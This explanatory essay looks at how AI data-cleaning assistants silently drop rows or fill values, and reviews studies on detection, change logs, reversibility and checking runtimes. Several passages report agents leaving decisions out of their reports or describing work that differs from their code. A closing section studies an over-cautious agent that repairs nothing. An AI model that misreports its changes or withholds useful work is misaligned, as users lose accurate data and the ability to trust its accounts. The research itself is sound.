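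In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023) watched 22 people with data-analysis experience at a large software company check answers from OpenAI's Code Interpreter. Most of the answers were wrong. Participants knew that there might be mistakes, and could see the explanation, the code, the original table and the intermediate tables.

In 41 of 52 checks, participants started with the AI's explanation or code. They often turned to the data only after noticing a possible problem. This order works for errors that are visible in the explanation, but the explanation doesn't mention a silent change, so the reader may never have a reason to open the table. One participant used the explanation and code to work out what the answer should look like, then accepted a wrong answer because it matched. Another looked through the data tables and noticed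 "Nivea Men" products that the AI had left out of a list of top-rated Nivea products.

Gu and colleagues also observed that participants often noticed errors faster when the AI had clearly stated its assumptions about the data. They didn't deliberately vary whether the AI did this, so the tasks with stated assumptions may have been easier.

People without technical training did worse. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, asked ten marketing and sales professionals to find flaws in eight AI-written analyses, warned them that the AI often made mistakes, and offered a bonus to the three who did best. Participants did not consistently catch any of the flaws, and all ten missed some that were serious enough to cause a bad decision. They flagged explicit mistakes more often than missing steps.

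The researchers had also edited the explanations to describe the code fully and accurately. Real summaries that omit dropped rows would give readers even less information.

The layout of the explanation affected how many people noticed one fairly obvious flaw. The user had asked about prices from $800 to $1,200, and the AI had tested only $1,000. Five of ten people noticed this when the explanation was in ordinary paragraphs, compared with eight of nine when it was broken into clear steps. When each step also listed alternative methods, only four of nine noticed. The groups were small, but the result suggests that extra detail can make an important point harder to notice.

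*How Wrangling Tools Shape Wrangling* (He, Rezig and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 40 experienced freelancers cleaned two datasets, each person using one of four tools: Excel, the visual cleaning tool OpenRefine, Jupyter (for writing code) or ChatGPT. People using ChatGPT often adopted its suggestions directly, and some felt confident because its step-by-step summaries were clear. The chat showed them less of the data, and errors stayed hidden unless users spotted them on their own.

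No tool produced consistently better results, so the study doesn't show that people clean data worse with ChatGPT. Participants in every group dropped rows or blanked values that had the wrong type. But someone who deletes a row in Excel knows they did it, while someone who has ChatGPT clean the data may not know a row is gone.

People catch some failures that automatic checks miss. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, documented 22 incidents in a personal assistant built on language models that each went unreported for 13 hours to 60 days. A person looking at the output caught roughly 70% of the silent failures, while more than 4,000 automated tests mostly kept passing. This was a single system, and the 70% figure can't include failures that nobody has found. One of the errors was a made-up report of a crisis at a software company, which is much easier to recognise than one wrong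 income among a thousand.

### What reviewers catch

A reviewer often sees the finished report but not the data. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarises controlled trials in which human peer reviewers found a quarter to a third of the errors that researchers had inserted into manuscripts, and training the reviewers helped little.

AI reviewers can do better on such tests, but missing information is hard for them to spot too. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by changing text and others by deleting it. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were deletions. In one case, Litvak had removed a statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged the omission.

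A silent change creates the same kind of gap in a report. The test didn't measure false alarms, however, and the best system made 512 comments to catch 71 errors. A user who received that many comments might miss the important ones.

Reviewers can also approve analyses that contradict each other. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave AI agents opposing beliefs about four disputed questions, such as whether immigration affects support for the welfare state. Agents given the same data tended to reach conclusions that fitted their beliefs. An AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160 analyses (86%) as free of major errors. Three people with PhD-level training in statistics or a related field reviewed each analysis in a sample of 40, and a majority passed 31 (78%).

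This experiment tested analytic choices, not hidden cleaning errors. Miao and colleagues planted no errors, and many of the analyses that passed may have been defensible, so the pass rates don't measure how often a reviewer would miss a dropped row or a filled cell. But the reviewers worked from a structured summary of each analysis, about as detailed as a typical publication, that included its sample restrictions and statistical model. If an agent had filled in 150 incomes and left this out of the summary, the reviewers would have had almost no way to find out.

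Reviewers do better when they can see the logs and code as well as the paper. Luo and colleagues had a language model judge whether AI-written papers contained methodological problems such as selective reporting. It was right 51% of the time with only the paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code.

Reviewers still have to use that material well. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Brodeur and colleagues that compared human teams, AI-assisted teams and AI-led teams at reproducing published research. The AI-led teams were substantially worse at finding coding and data errors. Newer models may have narrowed that gap.

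### Easy to prove with the original file

Silent changes are hard to notice, but they are easy to confirm if the original file survives, because a program can compare the two versions and list every changed cell and missing row. In the green innovation study, the student needed specialist knowledge to become suspicious. Once the spreadsheet was available, Smith could identify which countries' figures had been pasted into which others, such as 29 years of Japanese stock-market data under Iceland.

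It can be harder to prove that a dataset was invented than that a real one was changed. If the user supplied a real file, checking one value against it may be enough to show a mismatch. But if the assistant was supposed to collect the data itself, there may be no original to check, and the user would have to show that the claimed source doesn't exist or contains something else.

Silent changes are easy to prove by comparing the files, which is a good reason not to treat them as the greater danger in every case. But this protects the user only if somebody makes the comparison, and participants in the study by Gu and colleagues usually began with the explanation even when the original table was on the same screen. The comparison is impossible if the user has overwritten the original, and difficult if the rows have no identifiers and the assistant has reordered them. A manager who receives only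 the cleaned file, or a reader who sees only the published averages, has to rely on weaker checks.

Even a perfect comparison of the original and cleaned files shows only what changed. If an income went from blank to 1,700, the assistant may have guessed the number or found it in another table the user supplied, and you can't tell which from the two files alone.

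## How can the changes be made visible and reversible?

Explaining a change requires a record made during cleaning. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey of ways to track the origins of data, observes that people seldom document changes to tables, so the final dataset has no change log.

The survey describes DATALORE, a system by Lou and colleagues that tries to reconstruct the missing steps. A language model proposes a transformation, and the system accepts it if it turns the old table into the new one. Recording the steps from the start is safer, because this test can't distinguish between two rules that give the same result. For example, if the known incomes were 1,600, 1,700 and 1,800, filling a blank with either the average or the median would give 1,700.

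### Accounting for every row and cell

The simplest check is an equation:

rows in the original + rows added = rows in the cleaned file + rows removed.

Suppose a survey has 1,000 rows and the cleaned file has 948. The assistant should be able to explain the 52 missing rows, for example as 12 exact duplicates and 40 people with missing answers. If 30 of those 40 people gave no age and 15 gave no visit count, the reasons add up to 45, because five people gave neither and are counted twice. To make the total match, the assistant should count each row once, under the first rule that removed it.

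The first row count should come from the raw file, because software can skip badly formed lines while loading it. Each row also needs its own number before cleaning starts, because a join can drop some rows and duplicate others without changing the total.

Every changed cell should also have a rule that explains it. Suppose the assistant that cleaned the earlier five-person survey had returned this change log:

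| Person | Column | Original | New | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | income | *blank* | 1,700 | fill with the average of the remaining incomes |
| 3 | all | *blank*; 3,400; 2; full-time | *row removed* | drop rows with no age |
| 5 | work | "helps at uncle's shop" | informal | label family work as informal |

A program that compares the two files cell by cell produces a slightly different list. An equals sign marks an unchanged cell.

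| Person | Age | Income | Visits | Work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | = | = | = | = |
| 2 | = | *blank* → 1,700 | = | = |
| 3 | *removed* | *removed* | *removed* | *removed* |
| 4 | = | = | "2 or 3" → *blank* | = |
| 5 | = | = | = | "helps at uncle's shop" → informal |

The comparison accounts for all 20 original cells: 13 unchanged, three changed and four removed. But the log has no entry for Person 4's clinic visits. A conversion setting caused that change, so the assistant may not have detected it. The user therefore needs the comparison to find all the changes and the log to explain them. Comparing the whole files also makes the random lookups described earlier unnecessary.

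Standardising the dates in a large file can change 50,000 cells, too many for a user to read through one by one. The assistant's reply can give one line for each rule, with the number of cells it changed, and a separate file can list every change.

To make the changes reversible, the assistant should leave the original file untouched and save removed rows in a separate file. A new column, such as "income_filled", can hold "yes" for each row where the assistant filled in the income and "no" for the rest. An analyst can then exclude the filled values with one filter, or turn them back into blanks and use multiple imputation. Another column can keep the original text of converted entries.

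A user can test the log by applying it in reverse to the cleaned file and comparing the result with the original. In the example, Person 4's visits would still be blank, revealing that the log is missing an entry. Reversibility seems technically manageable, since all 72 reversible scripts in Fadlallah's experiment ran successfully.

### An instruction that asks for the accounts

A user can request all of this in advance:

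> Clean this file without filling in any missing values. Remove a row only if it exactly duplicates another. Treat blanks and -99 as missing. If you can't read an entry as a number or date, leave it as it is and list it for me. Number the rows before you start, and don't overwrite the original. Give me the cleaned file, a file of removed rows, and a log of every changed cell with its old value, new value and rule. In your reply, state the number of rows before and after cleaning, the number removed for each reason and the number of cells changed in each column, even if a count is zero. Have your code print these counts.

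Asking for zeros helps because a missing line could otherwise mean either that nothing changed or that the assistant failed to report a change. The missing-value rule should fit the file, so someone who wants gaps filled could instead name the columns and the method.

No published experiment appears to have tested a full instruction like this on silent changes, but some have tested parts of it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied whether a stated rule stops models from changing cells in *Cleaning or Recalling?*. They made a table that listed the wrong directors for well-known films, such as Stanley Kubrick for *Taken*, which Pierre Morel directed. They asked eight models to clean the table while leaving correct cells alone, and counted the directors in the table as correct. They then gave the models a second version of the request, which told them to trust the table over their own knowledge.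 The figures below are for five of the models and cover only films whose real director the model could name.

| Model | Directors replaced, ordinary request | Directors replaced, told to trust the table |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 53 of 57 | 0 of 57 |
| GLM-5.3 | 57 of 57 | 10 of 57 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 39 of 57 | 12 of 57 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 56 of 57 | 23 of 57 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 37 of 53 | 32 of 53 |

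Replacing Kubrick with Morel would be a sensible correction in most files, so the figures for ordinary requests aren't evidence of bad cleaning. The drop shows that an explicit rule can have a large effect, though how large depends on the model. The experiment didn't measure whether the models reported their changes.

The evidence on reporting is also mixed. An agent gave caveats more often when asked to plan first in Chen and Arifuzzaman's benchmark, and instructions that OpenAI added for Codex reduced omissions. But in the red-card analyses that Balaji and colleagues examined, agents told to document everything still left 7% to 9% of their decisions out of the written report.

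Asking a model to state its plan first may not help much on its own. In one version of Dutta and Moharir's test, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a structured form with the tables, filters and calculations it planned to use, then wrote its query. It answered 24 of 100 questions correctly, compared with 20 without the form, a difference that could easily be chance. In another version, the model wrote a plain-language summary before its query. Of these queries, 83 ran, but only 67 answers were consistent with both the query and the summary. Because a model's description of its work can differ from what its code does, the sample instruction calls for the code to print the counts.

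### Testing whether a change matters

Once the changes are visible, an analyst can undo them and recalculate, treating the data differently. In the earlier income survey, the average was 2,447, 2,500 or 2,080, depending on how the analyst handled the blanks.

For a yes-or-no question, the analyst can also calculate the most extreme results possible. Suppose 20% of the answers are missing and 60% of the rest are yes. The known yes answers make up 0.8 × 60% = 48% of everyone. The true share is therefore 48% if every missing answer is no, and 68% if every one is yes. In general, if a share m of the answers is missing and a share p of the known answers is yes, then

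(1 − m)p ≤ true share ≤ (1 − m)p + m.

The width of this range is m, no matter how many people took part. Filling the gaps with the most common answer, here "yes", gives 68%, the top of the range. If the respondents are a sample of a larger population, sampling error also adds about three points at each end with 1,000 people.

These bounds need no assumption about why answers are missing, but they are often too wide to settle the question. Here they include 50%, so they don't establish that a majority said yes. A tipping-point analysis calculates how unusual the missing answers would have to be to change the conclusion. The true share drops to 50% only if 10% of the missing answers are yes, because 48% + 0.1 × 20% = 50%. Someone who knows the survey can judge whether that is believable when 60% of the people who answered said yes.

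The same method works for incomes, although they have no natural maximum to set an upper bound. The region in the earlier survey gets extra funding if its average income is below 2,200. Counting the 150 blanks as zero gives an average of 2,080, so the true average is below 2,200 only if those 150 people earn less than 800 on average (2,080 + 0.15 × 800 = 2,200). This is unlikely unless a blank usually means no income, because reported incomes averaged 2,000 in the countryside and 3,000 in the city.

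Relationships between columns are harder to test. Lee, Tilling and colleagues (2021), in *Framework for the treatment and reporting of missing data in observational studies*, use the example of whether smoking at 14 is associated with educational attainment at 16. Of the 14,684 adolescents in their data, from in and around Bristol, England, 51% have no recorded smoking status at 14. Of these, 29.3% had reported at 13 that they had smoked, compared with 10.0% of the others, so the missing group probably includes more smokers.

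Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a crude test that counts everyone with a missing smoking status as a smoker. If the result hardly changes, they see no need for a subtler test. Otherwise, the analyst can make the imputed values gradually more likely to be "smoker" by adding a number, δ, to the log odds of smoking. Adding 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7, which raises a 10% chance of smoking to 23%. Adding 10 makes nearly everyone with an imputed value a smoker. The crude test is an extreme case, but it doesn't set a limit on how much the association could change. The change could be even larger if, for example, only the high achievers in the missing group smoked.

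According to Lee and colleagues, the choice of method for handling missing values makes little difference when less than 5% of records have them. That is reasonable for the percentage of yes answers in a yes-or-no column, which can change by at most five points. It is less safe for the average of a column with a few huge values. In the earlier example, losing the largest 2% of orders lowered the average by 15%.

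### What reporting guidelines ask for

Medical research already has standards for this kind of disclosure. Researchers who follow STROBE, a widely used checklist for observational studies, should report the number of participants at each stage, the number with missing data for each variable of interest, how they handled missing data, and any sensitivity analyses (reruns of the analysis under different assumptions).

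Lee and colleagues' TARMOS framework covers missing data in more detail. Researchers first write a plan that includes how they will treat missing values. They then examine the data, check that the plan still makes sense and carry it out. Finally, they describe the missing data and report the results of every analysis. The plan can include conditions, such as using only complete records if less than 5% of cases have gaps and little in the observed data predicts them, and multiple imputation otherwise. A user could give an assistant the same kind of rule.

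*A pragmatic workflow for handling missing PROM data in registry studies* applies similar ideas to questionnaires in which patients rate their own health. In this workflow, researchers report the complete-case estimate next to one that adjusts for who did not respond. They then find the tipping point and classify the conclusion as stable, sensitive or unstable.

But following these guidelines doesn't help if the data was silently changed beforehand. If an assistant has already filled the blanks, a researcher who counts missing values in the cleaned file will honestly report that there are none. *Regression without regrets*, a guide to examining data before a regression, assumes that data cleaning is already complete. The accounting therefore has to start with the raw file.

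### Software that checks each operation

Software can also record what an agent does, independently of what the agent later reports. With the Fail Loudly runtime, by Yan and colleagues, the agent has to choose from eight types of operation, such as loading a table, inspecting a column or running a database query, and specify the inputs. The runtime carries out the operation and records details of the result, such as the column names and row count. If joining 10,000 orders to a customer table leaves 9,100 rows, the record includes both numbers.

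The runtime also checks queries before they run. It can reject one that uses a column name that isn't in any of the tables, or that filters for a value missing from a complete list of the column's entries. It also prompts for a pairing rule when a query combines two tables without one. In one case, an agent without the runtime tried to put two top-five rankings side by side and got 25 rows, because it had matched every entry in one ranking with every entry in the other. The runtime accepts an empty result from a filter or join, since it may be correct, but sends the agent details that might explain it.

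Yan and colleagues tested the runtime on 1,054 tasks from three benchmarks and compared it with DS-STAR, the agent that produced the 405 silent errors mentioned earlier, using the same language model for both. They also tested the runtime with parts removed.

| Set-up | Silent errors in 1,054 tasks |
|---|---|
| DS-STAR | 405 |
| Full runtime | 289 |
| Runtime without its checks and feedback | 377 |
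| Runtime without its initial search for evidence in the files | 409 |

The full runtime reduced silent errors by 29%. Tasks with no result also fell, from 84 to 24, so the reduction didn't come from refusing to answer. The checks seem to depend on good evidence, because without the initial search, silent errors were as common as with DS-STAR. Even with the extra checking, the system cost less than DS-STAR on one benchmark of 104 tasks, at $1.16 in total compared with $3.47.

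The runtime still made silent errors on more than a quarter of the tasks. Among delivered results, mistakes in transforming data fell from 12.4% to 3.7%, while mistakes in choosing which data to include fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%. The runtime skips a check when it lacks the evidence for it or doesn't support the query's structure. It also can't determine what the user meant. A query that excludes everyone with no recorded age uses a real column and a valid condition, so none of the checks described above would reject it. The row counts would show the loss if someone looked at them.

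Yan and colleagues audited only runs that scored zero, so partly correct answers could contain further silent errors. They also checked whether results were right, but not whether the agent told the user about its changes.

### Records that people can read

Complete records can be too long to be useful. In *MUSE*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven data scientists who used AI tools and found that raw logs made it hard to judge whether an analysis made sense. Three of them didn't inspect every intermediate step and relied on the tool unless a result looked wrong.

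A system called MUSE rewrites an agent's log at five levels of detail, from an overview down to the code, and attaches warnings to suspicious steps. In a study of 15 people, those using MUSE finished their tasks in 17 minutes on average, 35% and 9% faster than people in the two comparison groups, and felt more confident in the results. With only about five people per group, the 9% difference could easily be due to chance, and greater confidence doesn't show that MUSE users caught more errors.

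*LEDGER* (2026) describes another approach, which links each finding to the tables and files behind it. In its example, an agent cleans hourly air-quality readings and describes the typical daily pattern. A reviewer can trace that finding through a plot and the intermediate tables to the source file, and can also see the agent's row-count check. The example is a demonstration, so it doesn't show how many silent changes reviewers would find.

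### Fixed cleaning programs

A language model can also write a cleaning program instead of editing the data itself. In *TABCLEAN* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026), a person first corrects a sample of rows, between 110 and 369 in the tests. Language models use the sample to write a program and improve it over several rounds. The system then runs the best version on the full table without using a model again.

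The program must read every value as text, which prevents accidental type conversion. It must also return the same columns and rows in the same order, so it cannot drop rows. Each repair has a guard, a condition that a cell must meet before the program can change it. For example, one rule changes "7.0" to "7" only if the cell contains a whole number followed by a decimal point and zeros. The program leaves ambiguous entries alone. Anyone who can read code can inspect the rules, and the same file always gives the same result.

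On a tax table with 200,000 rows, the program made 118,150 correct repairs. Creating the program cost eight cents in model fees, compared with $93.49 for a system that asked a model about the data directly. Across six test datasets, TabClean repaired between 68% and 98% of the errors, with a precision of 0.99 or 1.00. In this study, precision fell only when the program changed a cell that was already correct. Replacing one wrong value with another counted as a missed repair, so perfect precision doesn't mean every change was right.

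The tax program also shows how a guarded rule can do damage. One rule removes leading zeros from postal codes, so "00627" becomes "627". The benchmark's supposedly clean data had no leading zeros, so these changes counted as correct repairs. In real use, they could break a join with another table.

Yang and colleagues found the same problem in Rayyan, a benchmark dataset of medical articles. A spreadsheet conversion had apparently scrambled dates in its "clean" version, turning 1/1/13 into 1/13/01. Of the 461 repairs for which TabClean received credit, 434 (94%) reproduced this scrambling. When Yang and colleagues checked 44 of the dates against PubMed, the year matched in 42 of the "dirty" entries but in only one of the "clean" ones.

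A fixed program repeats any mistake in the examples it learned from. But the mistake is in a rule that someone can find and correct, and a program is easier to rerun than thousands of separate edits by a model. Wang and colleagues warn that a saved program can become unsuitable if the meaning or format of a column changes.

### The cost of caution

An agent can avoid harmful changes by changing nothing. Fadlallah compared seven set-ups on credit, health and radiation data, in 126 runs. In half of the runs, he planted 30 to 33 errors and five unusual but valid values that the system should leave alone. The most cautious agent could repair a value only if it found evidence for the repair. Otherwise, it had to flag the value, preserve it or refer it to a person. The table shows four of the set-ups.

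| Set-up | Flagged problems that were real | Planted errors found | Combined score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profiling tool without a language model | 69% | 48% | 0.56 |
| Language model with a profile of the data | 73% | 20% | 0.31 |
| The same, with Python checks | 88% | 27% | 0.40 |
| Full conservative agent | 89% | 30% | 0.42 |

The profiling tool, which looks for blanks, duplicates, wrong types and values outside the expected range, had the best combined score. It raised more false alarms than the conservative agent but found many more errors. It was also less safe, since about 6% of its proposed repairs would have changed values it should have left alone, and another 17% didn't match any planted case.

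The conservative agent made no unsafe or unnecessary changes, but it made no direct repairs either. Its caution had no measurable safety benefit, because the version without the conservative policy also made no unsafe or unnecessary changes. Finding a suspicious value was much easier than working out the correct one. In every set-up, the proposed repair contained the correct value less than 3% of the time, so the conservative policy prevented few good repairs.

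These results may not apply to current leading models. Fadlallah used gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, and showed it at most ten sample rows. A stronger agent with access to the whole file might find and repair more.

The profiling tool was also much faster, taking less than a tenth of a second per run on the unaltered datasets, while the conservative agent took 139 seconds on average. A user can therefore run a profiling tool before and after any assistant cleans a file, and ask about every change in the row count, the number of blanks or the range of values.
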